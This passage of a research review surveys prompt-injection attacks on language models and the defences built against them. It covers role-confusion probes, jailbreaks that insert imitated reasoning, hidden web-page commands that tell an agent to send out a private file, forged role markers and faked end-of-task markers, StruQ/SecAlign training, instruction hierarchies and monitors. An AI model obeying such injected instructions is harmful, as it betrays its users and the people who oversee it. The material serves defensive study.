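| Review sentences | 60% | 15% | 76.5% | 87.1% |
| Advertisements | 45% | 24% | 68.1% | 80.5% |

The third step, which discarded between 25% and 40% of the new examples, was essential. Without it, the share of outputs that matched their tag was 7 to 12 points lower. For headlines it fell to 73%, which is worse than using none of the steps. A model that often fails to follow its tags will write many wrongly tagged examples, and training on those makes it follow tags even less.

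The figures for advertisements are probably too favourable, because the classifier that filtered the new examples also graded the final model. Five professional judges also found an improvement, but only about half as large, from 52.1% to 58.4%. They rated the quality of the writing slightly higher too. A cruder filter gave most of the benefit.

FAST assumes that every tag makes sense in every context, but Chai and colleagues point out that this isn't always true. One of their review tags calls for a sentence about the authors' rebuttal, so if there was no rebuttal, a model that follows the tag has to make one up.

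### When style and role tag disagree

Chat training has the same flaw in an extreme form. Messages in user tags tend to be questions or requests. In models that reason before answering, the private notes have their own role tag and read like analysis. Style matches the tag nearly all the time, so a model could learn to recognise a role by its style and still do almost as well in training.

To find out whether models do this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built what they call role probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the vectors that represent each token partway through the layers. The researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of each passage, which differed only in the role tag around them: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. For every token's hidden state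 h, the probe learned to give the probability of each role r:

p(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·h + bₖ)

The probe learns the vectors w and numbers b. Since the five copies contain the same words, the probe can't use style or subject to tell them apart, so it has to rely on the tag's effect on the hidden states. Its output for a token can be called the token's user score, reasoning score and so on.

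The first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two openly available models. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's 5%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%, although a probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have detected no reasoning. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning again scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

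They repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 200 real conversations and four models. The table gives the average scores for user-written text, first in its proper user tags and then in tool tags.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
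| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score in the third column does not fall to about zero, as it would if tags alone determined it. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and describe tags as "weak offsets" to the effect of style. Text in the style of an assistant was even harder to relabel and kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. A token's position also affected its system score more than a system tag did. Edelman and colleagues, too, distinguish cues in a text's content from cues in its structure.

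The table gives a rough estimate of how much a role tag changes the odds. For gpt-oss-120b, the odds of user over tool were about 23 to 1 in user tags and 8 to 1 in tool tags, so switching the tag changed them by a factor of about three. The factor is about four for Nemotron and five for Qwen. (The first model's tool score in user tags rounds to zero, so its factor can't be calculated.) These are ratios of averages rather than averages of ratios, but they are far from infinite odds. On neutral web text, the same tags left a clear enough trace for a probe to learn. This pattern fits the view well, because the tag's effect is visible when the words give no hint of a role and nearly disappears when they do.

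The probes can't establish the further claim by Ye and colleagues that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. A linear probe reads only a few directions in a space of thousands, and it was trained on text that had no style to compete with the tag. A model might still hold a record of the true tag in directions the probe doesn't read. The scores show that style and tags shift the hidden states in overlapping directions, and that style has the stronger effect.

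### How well the scores predict attacks

To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, the researchers put 313 harmful requests from a standard test set into user messages, along with text that resembled a model's own reasoning. The tags around the messages were genuine and correct. Six OpenAI models that had carried out at most 4% of such requests without the added text carried out about 60% on average with it. The rates were 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models and over 80% for the others. The average was similar whether the inserted reasoning was plausible (63%) or absurd (60%), which suggests that the models were not judging it as an argument.

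The style of the inserted text mattered. When another model reworded the text in ordinary prose but kept its content, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. The original insertions had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%.

Ye and colleagues then ranked all 626 attempts, original and reworded, by reasoning score. The attack succeeded in 9% of cases in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. These figures may overstate how well the score predicts success, because half the attempts were reworded versions with both low scores and low success. A measure that only distinguished reworded attempts from originals would also have produced a steep rise.

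A second test avoids some of this problem. The researchers asked an agent, a model that can use tools on its own, to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways, then measured the user score of the command's tokens before the model wrote anything. Over 1,000 attempts, the command's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The score predicted success even among surrounding texts that claimed the same role for the command.

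The attack rates were measured on models from late 2025. Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models mostly resisted imitated reasoning. The probe results come from open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work.

### Does the role signal cause compliance?

A score can predict an attack's success without measuring something that causes it. Style might change the role signal, which might then make the model comply. Or style might change the role signal and separately make the model comply, in which case correcting the signal would not stop the attack. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, compares the role signal in the second case to a thermometer, which can show that someone is sick, though cooling it would not cure them.

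Mogford repeated the study on gpt-oss-20b using a single consumer graphics card, and the main results were in the same direction. Two of his findings suggest that the reasoning score is an indicator of the effect rather than its cause. Among insertions of the same style, the score no longer predicted much. About 95% of the difference in hidden states between original and reworded insertions also lay outside the directions that the probe reads.

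Mogford also tried to change the role signal directly by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states as it runs, without changing the text. On 16 harmful requests, he raised the reasoning score of reworded insertions to about 0.93. They still succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for original insertions with the same score. He then steered along a direction built to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and this barely changed the success rate either. His method was evidently too weak to change the model's decision, so the first result is not evidence that the role signal has no effect.

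A stronger method had the opposite fault. When he replaced the hidden states of the original insertions with those of the reworded ones, success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. He withdrew his claim that the role signal had no causal effect and called the question unresolved.

In a reply below Mogford's post, a member of Ye's team agreed that the probes measure the role signal without identifying its cause, but relied on the agent test instead. That test changed only the text around the command. The team member argued that anything that raised both the user score and compliance would therefore have to respond to claims about role, resemble the effect of a real tag and influence obedience, which would more or less make it the role signal. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because some framings may have set the command apart from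 the rest of the page, which could make it look more like a user's message and also make it harder to overlook.

A later experiment, from July 2026, comes closer to an answer. It used the same model and the same kind of agent task, with one version of the web page that attributed the hidden command to the user and one that attributed it to a tool. The experimenters averaged the hidden states of the command's tokens in each version and subtracted:

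v = mean(h | attributed to user) − mean(h | attributed to tool)

They then added multiples of v to the hidden states of commands attributed to a tool. As the multiple grew, the user score approached 100% and the attack success rate climbed from near zero to almost 80%. Subtracting v from commands attributed to the user lowered the rate to almost zero. They did 50 runs at each strength. As a control, they used random vectors, with 20 runs each, and these did not produce the same increase.

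The two results don't contradict each other, because Mogford steered with the probe's own direction, which is good for prediction but need not be the one that drives the model's behavior. The new result is good evidence that something in the difference between "from the user" and "from a tool" causes compliance. It is less certain what that something is, because v contains everything that the two attributions change, possibly including a general expectation that an order is about to follow. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of attack, and it did not test the reasoning role, so Mogford's doubts about that role stand.

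### Giving the tag more weight

Training determines how much weight a tag has, so those who trust trained-in tags can reply that different training could give it more. FAST supports this. The odds example suggests that weakening the influence of the text does more than strengthening the tag. Making the tag a hundred times stronger only doubled the number of contrary sentences needed to outweigh it. If each sentence instead favoured the forum by 1.2 to 1 rather than 3 to 1, it would take 22 of them to outweigh the original tag, and at 1 to 1 no number would be enough. FAST weakens the influence of the text by pairing the same contexts with different tags until the context is a poor guide.

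For role tags, the equivalent is to train on conversations in which style and tag disagree. A tool message might contain text written exactly like a user's request, and the correct response would be to treat it as information. Developers already do something similar when they train models to respect the instruction hierarchy, and the improved resistance of closed models by June 2026 suggests that training can help.

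Ye and colleagues doubt that training has taught these models to read the tags. They say a model may resist an attack because it recognises that the command is inside a tool message and so has no authority, however it is worded. Or it may recognise a type of command that it saw in training. Both give a good score on a fixed test, but only the first carries over to new wording. As evidence for the second, they cite people who attacked late-2025 models and adapted their attempts until something worked. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against models with almost perfect scores on standard tests.

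Recognising attacks by their appearance also has drawbacks. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning, since it can't tell the two apart by tag. Its reasoning then becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do. Likewise, a model that learns to distrust every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse legitimate ones.

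Timing may be another obstacle. Before chat models had role tags, people typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of their text, which worked because the model had seen written dialogues in pretraining. Models could thus use plain words and style to tell who was speaking before they had reserved tokens for it. Training that introduces role tags only at the end has to overcome these older associations, and Maini and colleagues' results with safety tags added late in training give some reason to think that its effect could fade.

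How much weight a tag needs depends on its purpose. Context should sometimes override an attribute tag, such as when the tag specifies a sentence about a rebuttal that never took place. A role tag on a stranger's web page has to override whatever the page contains, however much the stranger writes. Role probes are one way to check whether a new training method has achieved this. User-like text inside tool tags should lose its high user score if the model has learned to read the tag, but keep it if the model has only learned to spot known attacks.

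## The view that tags are safe if outsiders cannot write them

In both views so far, a tag's reliability depends on what the model has learned. Engineers from computer security hold instead that a tag can carry authority if the software around the model guarantees that only the trusted side can set it. The model then only has to learn to obey tagged instructions and no others.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) support this view with two historical examples. Early telephone exchanges sent control signals over the same line as the voice, and a 2,600-hertz tone signaled to the switch that the caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, so people used it to make free calls. Phone companies stopped them by separating the control signals from the voice. Databases had the same flaw when programs pasted a visitor's text into a command, and programmers fixed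 it by passing the command and the text as separate arguments.

StruQ applies this fix to language models. The developer's program passes the instruction and the data separately to software called the front end, which combines them into one sequence of tokens. The separation then depends on the markers between them, unlike in designs that give instructions and data separate embeddings.

### Keeping markers out of untrusted text

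The first layer of protection is the reserved token. StruQ adapts an older format in which each part opened with three hash marks, a word such as "instruction" and a colon. Anyone can type these, so StruQ replaces them with five reserved tokens. Each reserved token initially has the embedding of the text it replaces, because fine-tuning was too short for the model to learn an embedding from scratch.

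The second layer keeps outsiders from producing those tokens. If R is the set of reserved ids and enc(s) is the list of ids that the tokenizer makes from an outsider's text s, the software has to ensure that

enc(s) contains no member of R, for every possible s

One tokenizer option is meant to stop typed markers from being converted into special tokens, but Zhan and colleagues found that it misses the markers around tool output in 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations. StruQ's front end instead deletes typed markers before tokenization. Deleting one marker can join the fragments on either side into another, so the filter repeats until a pass changes nothing. It always finishes because every pass that changes the text also shortens it. Deletion can damage harmless text, though, because StruQ also removes every pair of hash marks, which many documents use for headings.

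The third layer deals with look-alike markers. StruQ removes paired hash marks because early tests showed that they could sometimes pass for the real marker, but no list can cover every imitation. Chen and colleagues tried nine near-copies, with changes such as different capitals, a missing colon or a typing error. These worked in 61% to 92% of cases against an ordinary Llama model, compared with 96% for the exact markers. None worked in more than 1% of cases against StruQ. The filter caught only one of the nine, so the model's training must have stopped the others.

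The reserved tokens made little difference in these tests. When the researchers wrote some or all of the markers as ordinary text but kept the filter and the training, attacks that imitated the markers still succeeded only 1% of the time. The version that used reserved tokens for every marker wrote slightly better answers, and Chen and colleagues also value it as protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

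### Training the model to obey only the marked part

The last layer is a form of fine-tuning. It starts from a public collection of instructions, many with accompanying data, and a good answer to each.

1. Half of the examples stay as they are.
2. In a quarter, a program adds an instruction from another example to the end of the data.
3. In the remaining quarter, it first adds a false answer and imitation markers, as if the original task were finished, and then the stray instruction.
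4. The model trains to give the original answer in every case.

Examples without data stay unchanged throughout. The stray instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, so the model can't tell them apart by their wording and has to use their position. FAST applies the same principle by making the context useless as a clue.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately, using ordinary text markers and no filter. The best of six handwritten attacks succeeded 41% of the time against the undefended model. Training with the second step alone reduced the success rate to 16%, the third alone to 3%, and the two together to 0%. Training the model to reject unfamiliar markers instead raised the rate to 70%.

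The table gives attack success rates for the full system on 208 tasks. In nearly all the tests, the inserted instruction was to print a fixed phrase.

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction in the data | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Faked end of task, exact markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
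| Faked end of task, best near-copy | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Wording refined by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Characters optimised against the model | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Answer quality barely changed. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's 67.2% of the time before and 67.6% after. For Mistral, the rate went from 80.0% to 78.7%.

Zero successes in 208 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.4%, and that bound applies only to attacks of the same kind. The last two attacks don't need a forged marker. The last requires access to the model's internals and about 256,000 trials per task, which few attackers could manage. The second-to-last needs only about 100 queries, so its 36% success rate against Mistral is more worrying in practice.

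### Learning which answer to avoid

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace the weakness to StruQ's loss. For an input x that contains a stray instruction, and a secure answer y₊ that ignores it, StruQ minimises

L = −log p(y₊ | x)

This makes the secure answer more probable but does not directly constrain the probability of any other particular answer. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L possible answers of length L, and the one the attacker wants can stay fairly probable while the secure one becomes more probable.

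SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. Besides y₊, each example has an insecure answer y₋, which responds to the stray instruction. Nobody has to write it, because it is the good answer from the example that supplied the stray instruction. Training compares the model's probability for each answer with that of a frozen copy from before training:

r(y) = β · log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

L = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

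Here p₀ is the frozen copy's probability and β is a constant set to 0.1. At the start both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the log probability of the insecure answer falls by 30 while that of the secure one stays the same, the gap between the scores becomes 3 and the loss drops to 0.05. This method, direct preference optimisation, is a standard way to teach models which answers people prefer. On one Llama model it lowered the average log probability of the insecure answer to −300, compared with −140 under StruQ.

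Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of optimised attack and counted the attacker's best result. Success rates against Mistral-7B-Instruct were 89% with no defence, 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rates were 97%, 45% and 8%. With SecAlign, handwritten attacks never succeeded, and the models' answers on ordinary tasks were as good as before.

### A defence that learned the wrong rule

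In *Meta-SecAlign*, members of the same team (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) later found a serious flaw when they applied SecAlign to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On AgentDojo, which tests agents on tasks such as managing email and payments with tools, the share of tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

The training data explains much of the collapse. SecAlign always put the stray instruction at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last, regardless of its role tag. In an agent, the user's request often comes after instructions in the system message. The trained model ignored the request and returned an empty reply. The second view would predict something like this, since position and tag had always gone together in training.

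Meta-SecAlign puts untrusted text under its own role tag, "input", and changes the training in two ways. It places 45% of the stray instructions at the beginning of the data, 45% at the end, and 10% after a faked end of task. It also has the original model write both the secure and the insecure answers, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. When GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the answers instead, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time on one test of instructions hidden in text, compared with 4.0% with the model's own answers.

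| Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, tool tasks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, instructions in text | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, optimised characters | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% on tool tasks means little because its agent did almost nothing, which made it hard to hijack. Chen and colleagues could not fully explain the rise to 84.5% of tasks completed with Meta-SecAlign, which lowered the figure by one or two points on three other models. In a separate test, they asked the model to reword commands without carrying them out. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%, which suggests that it had learned to treat marked text as material to work on.

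The last row is the least reassuring, because almost half of the optimised attacks still worked. Even on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the original SecAlign failed to stop 28.8% of such attacks. The earlier figure of 8% came from a slightly older model of the same size with a different input format, and evidently did not hold for the newer model and format.

### Ranking several roles

StruQ distinguishes only instructions from data, but a chat system has more than two parties. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of access. Wallace and colleagues proposed three levels for a model (system, user and tool) and trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between them.

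OpenAI has since added a developer level and, in March 2026, published a new training method. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be all possible answers and Cᵢ the answers that role i would accept, going down from system to tool. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, so only the system message applies. If the user instead asks for a reply in French, both instructions apply.

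Each training task has a high-priority instruction, a gap for a lower-priority message and a short program that grades the answer. The instructions are easy to follow, such as to include a certain word, so a failure shows that the model ranked the messages wrongly. An attacker model fills the gap by trying a message on the current version of the model being trained, receiving the grade and revising the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and training reinforces the answers that pass. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

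After they applied this to GPT-5 Mini, the share of conflicts it resolved correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests. For conflicts between system and developer messages, the share stayed at 86%. The model also improved against attacks that included a fake system message, and its score on a fixed internal test of prompt injection rose from 44% to 100%.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success and unlimited revisions. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of their assignments and the trained model on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model (52, compared with 33). The trained model had a perfect score on the internal test. That test used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that a fixed test can miss attacks that people find.

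*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations at the top as more serious than those at the bottom.

Correct labels matter more when a model is better trained to respect privileged roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes correct labelling as a security requirement, because such a model will give more weight to any text that ends up in those roles. Ordinary training data strengthens this tendency, since models in recorded conversations nearly always follow the system message.

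### Tags that prove who wrote them

Cryptography offers a way to tie a label to its author. In a message authentication code, the sender combines a message m with a secret key k to compute a short tag:

t = MAC(k, m)

The receiver, who also has the key, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the tag. Someone without the key can only guess the tag. A 128-bit tag has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Even a small change to the message requires a different tag. A reserved token, by contrast, is public and the same in every conversation.

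*FATH* (2024) defends against prompt injection with authentication tags based on hashes, which are short codes computed from longer texts. It works while the model is in use, by placing the user's instruction and the outside text in a template. It counts an attack as successful if the model's output answers the inserted instruction. This is the right test because a tag can be impossible to forge and still fail to influence the model.

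Much depends on whether ordinary code or the model checks the tag. If code checks it before the model sees the text, the code can discard anything that fails or mark it as untrusted, and no wording will change the result. If the secret is part of the prompt and the model must follow only the instructions that carry it, the secret becomes another input that affects the scores of the next tokens. An attacker could also get the model to repeat the secret, so the software would need a new one for each request.

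A valid tag shows only that someone with the key approved this exact text. If a trusted program copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into a message and then signs the message, the tag is valid even though the stranger wrote the paragraph.

For all of these defences, engineers can examine the tokenizer and the filter to prove that no outside text produces a reserved id. There is no comparable proof that the model will ignore every instruction in the data, so researchers can only try some texts and count the failures.

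### When a template flattens the roles

Chen and colleagues assume in *Meta-SecAlign* that the software knows which text is trusted and that untrusted text can't break out of its role. Many applications don't meet this condition because they build their prompts with a templating engine, which fills blanks in a prepared text, and send the result to the model as a single user message. The developer's instructions and any untrusted document then share one role, and only markers typed into the text separate them.

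Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, a popular engine of this kind that programmers first used for web pages. By default, Handlebars rewrites characters that have a special meaning on a web page, such as angle brackets, but developers can also insert text raw. Rashidi counted how many types of forged role markers passed through the default setting unchanged. He then tested four models with 16 scenarios, three times each. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model whose attack success rates left the most room for the setting to make a difference. An attack succeeded if the model dropped its task and wrote a word chosen by the attacker.

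| Marker family | Types unchanged | Attack success, raw | Attack success, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Speaker names with a colon | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML (OpenAI's older format) | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

The default setting helps only when a marker contains a character with special meaning in HTML, so it does nothing for headings or speaker names. The documentation contains no warning about this. Each row is based on only 16 different scenarios, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the count of unchanged markers is exact because it doesn't involve a model.

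However, a bare instruction with no markers worked about 90% of the time, so markers were not the main problem. The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of setting. Across all families, the default setting lowered success from 68% to 54% for GPT-4o mini, from 97% to 91% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 96% to 94% for GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model. Claude Haiku 4.5, also from 2025, never followed the inserted instruction under either setting.

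Rashidi considers his figures a lower bound for some systems, because the markers in his tests sat inside a user message and reached the models as ordinary text. If a server turned a surviving marker into its reserved id, the model would receive what looks like a real change of speaker. He recommends keeping the default setting but also neutralising the markers of the format actually in use, and separating instructions from data before they reach the model.

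### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these defences' good results on fixed attacks show little about how they would fare against attackers who adapt. Ye and colleagues make the same objection to role training. Chen and colleagues accept the point in *Meta-SecAlign*, writing that strong adaptive attacks still beat their model and that prompt injection is not solved.

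One response is to train against attacks that adapt, as Guo and colleagues did with their attacker model. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for the SecAlign family. At each step, an attacker model proposes several wordings for each stray instruction, the model being trained responds to each, and a judge model scores how well each wording worked. Training then uses the most effective wording for each example. This took 18 hours on 16 processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Meta-SecAlign took under half an hour on eight similar processors for a model of the same size. The team released the attacks it found as a fixed training set so that others would not have to repeat the search. They chose to search over wordings, so the training does not include attacks that optimise individual characters using the model's internals.

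Another reply is to add a monitor, a second copy of the model that judges whether each answer respects the hierarchy. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of their improved model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. Adding the monitor slowed the climb considerably. It also reduced the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. On fixed tests, similar additions had helped the improved model little and made it somewhat less capable, so a developer who looked only at those tests might have left the monitor out.

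## The view that control should travel outside the text

A fourth view is that control signals should reach the model through a control channel, a separate route that no text can enter. StruQ and its successors stop outsiders from producing a reserved token, but the trusted tag and the outsiders' words still reach the model in one sequence, where they can compete. In probe tests by Ye and colleagues, a model's reasoning still registered as reasoning after the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags.

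The argument rests on how attention works. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token j a score aⱼ and mixes their vectors with the weights

wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

Attention weights add up to one, so a tag and the text after it share a fixed total. If all scores were equal, a tag followed by 999 other tokens would get 0.1% of the weight. A trained model can give the tag a much higher score, but an attacker's text can get high scores too, especially if it looks like a tag. In a separate channel, only the control signals share the total. With 24 signals and equal scores, each gets about 4% of the weight, however long the text is.

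A separate channel guarantees only that text can't add, alter or displace a signal. The model still combines the signal with the text, and only training can make it give the signal enough weight.

### Signals borrowed from another model

Castillo and colleagues built two models with such a channel, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, with about 3 billion and 412 million parameters. They wanted a developer to be able to ask for almost any property of a text, so they needed far more than the two labels of Korbak and colleagues. They took their signals from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's hidden state h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

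h ≈ Σₙ aₙ·dₙ, with most of the aₙ equal to zero

Each entry dₙ is a feature, and aₙ shows how active it is. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as loans and mortgages, so the list of active features gives a rough description of the text.

The dictionary, made for Google's Gemma 3 4B, had 65,536 features, many of them redundant or hard to interpret. The researchers dropped very rare and very common features and had another model reject unclear ones, which left 16,261. (They checked 150 of that model's decisions by hand and agreed with about 80%.) They then merged features with similar meanings and kept the groups that best covered the training text. Mancelle-3B ended up with 844 of these groups, or units. Its training had six steps.

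1. A program cuts each document into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, it swaps what follows for the continuation of another document. This is splicing.
3. Gemma reads each segment on its own, and the autoencoder records which units are active in it.
4. The program picks up to 48 active units as positive signals and up to 48 inactive ones as negative signals, usually far fewer of each.
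5. An encoder, a second network as large as the one that writes, turns the signals into vectors. The writing network, or decoder, consults them in every layer while it learns to predict the segment.
6. The decoder also learns to predict which units will be active in the next segment.

In the fifth step, the decoder uses cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention except that the vectors it attends to come from the encoder, a separate network. Nothing the decoder reads or writes can change those vectors.

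Chai and colleagues found that a model neglects a headline tag if the text already reveals the same thing, and splicing addresses this problem. If two topics are equally common and the text so far predicts the next segment's topic with 95% accuracy, a signal naming the topic can save the model at most 0.29 bits per segment, the remaining uncertainty. If splicing makes 15% of boundaries lead to a random segment, accuracy falls to 88% and the possible saving rises to 0.52 bits. Negative signals at a spliced boundary add to this effect because they name what the original continuation contained and the new one lacks.

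The last step is necessary because the signals in training come from the text that the model has to predict, and that text doesn't exist yet when the trained model is writing. The model therefore predicts the signals itself, one segment ahead, unless a developer replaces them. These predictions keep the channel in use, but they don't make the model a better writer because they contain no information beyond the text it has read.

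After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned Mancelle on about 1.25 million conversations. In 361,000 of these, another model had written the assistant's reply around an unrelated concept, so that Mancelle would learn to follow the channel in conversation too.

### What steering looks like

A developer can specify a concept with sample replies or a one-sentence description. For sample replies, the software takes each unit's average activity in replies with the concept and subtracts its average in replies without it. For a description, a small trained network converts the sentence into units. Either method produces a target, which the software blends with the model's own predictions at a strength from 0 to 6. At 6, the target replaces the predictions completely.

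The channel changes what the model says as well as how it says it. The tests paired concepts with unrelated everyday questions. In one, the concept was financial terms for loans and mortgages, and the question was why Kobe beef is so expensive. At strength 1, Mancelle-3B wrote about breeding and marbling. At strength 6, it compared the beef to "a blue-chip stock with favorable credit risk", and also called it a high-frequency trading asset, which is nonsense.

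A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept was present. It agreed with a human rater 60% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 54% of the time. When sample replies specified the concept, Mancelle-3B scored 0.27 with no steering, 0.37 at strength 3, 1.00 at strength 5 and 1.31 at strength 6. The developer's target therefore has to replace most of the model's own signals before it has much effect.

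### Attacks on the steered model

For comparison, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with no control channel, on the same steered conversations with the concept written into the prompt. One version of the prompt used an instruction in ordinary sentences, and the other used a list of Mancelle's units with a level for each, which amounts to a set of attribute tags.

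In these tests, the adversary adds a suffix to the user's question to try to remove the concept while leaving a usable answer. The researchers produced suffixes in three ways, for 50 concepts with ten questions each.

- In the suffix search, a language model that sees only the replies proposes up to eight suffixes per concept and keeps those that lower the score.
- The trained attacker is a small model that practises against one concept for 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, also seeing only the replies.
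- A soft prompt consists of four vectors in place of words, which a program optimises using the model's internals. The vectors can be free, or restricted to mixtures of real tokens' embeddings.

The table gives the concept score after each attack, with the share of the original score in brackets. The first column of figures comes from the suffix search. The original scores varied by up to 0.08 between tests.

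| How the model gets the concept | Before attack | Suffix search | Trained attacker | Free soft prompt | Restricted soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel, from sample replies | 1.33 | 1.23 (92%) | 1.33 (96%) | 1.06 (81%) | 1.24 (91%) |
| Channel, from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 (88%) | 1.16 (98%) | 0.97 (81%) | 1.07 (92%) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 (85%) | 1.14 (69%) | 0.56 (33%) | 0.56 (33%) |
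| List of units in the prompt | 1.26 | 0.92 (73%) | 1.01 (82%) | 0.44 (36%) | 0.51 (42%) |

The channel has only a small advantage against the suffix search. The model with an instruction in its prompt lost a larger share of its score but still expressed the concept more strongly than Mancelle. This comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because that model received instructions of the same form in training and in the test, while Mancelle's target came from a different procedure than its training signals.

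Much of the prompt's resistance came from training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, which are more capable but had not trained on steered conversations, kept only 26% and 19% of their scores when the concept was in the prompt, as the trained-in view would predict.

The methods differ more clearly under the stronger attacks. The researchers counted a concept as broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 while fluency fell by no more than 0.5, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The trained attacker broke 21 of the 47 concepts that the instruction had successfully steered and 11 of 33 for the list of units. Against the channel, it broke 2 of 37 with sample replies and 1 of 33 with descriptions.

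The percentages for soft prompts overstate how well the prompt-based models did, because even an unsteered reply scores about 0.27. Under the free soft prompt, the channel with sample replies kept about 77% of its score above that level, and the instruction and the list of units each kept about a fifth.

### A matched comparison

Pythia differs from Mancelle in its training data and design, so the channel may not account for some of the gap. The researchers therefore trained two ordinary decoders on the same data as Mancelle-400M. One had 399 million parameters, close to Mancelle's total. The other had 286 million and no encoder, and was identical to Mancelle's decoder except that it had no cross-attention.

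They steered these models with prompts, with vectors added to the hidden states, and with a small add-on trained separately for each concept. After the four attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 with sample replies, while no method on either ordinary decoder scored above 0.93. But the ordinary decoders kept about the same share of their original scores as Mancelle did. None of their methods started above 0.91, so there was little steering to remove. At this size, the experiment shows that the channel steers more strongly, but not that its steering is harder to undo.

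A more important missing comparison is with a model trained from the start with the same signals written as tags in its text. Mancelle had its signals throughout pretraining, whereas the ordinary decoders never had them and Pythia received the concept only in fine-tuning. The missing comparison would show how much of the resistance comes from the separate channel and how much from early training. Proponents of the first view would attribute it to early training, and these results don't rule that out.

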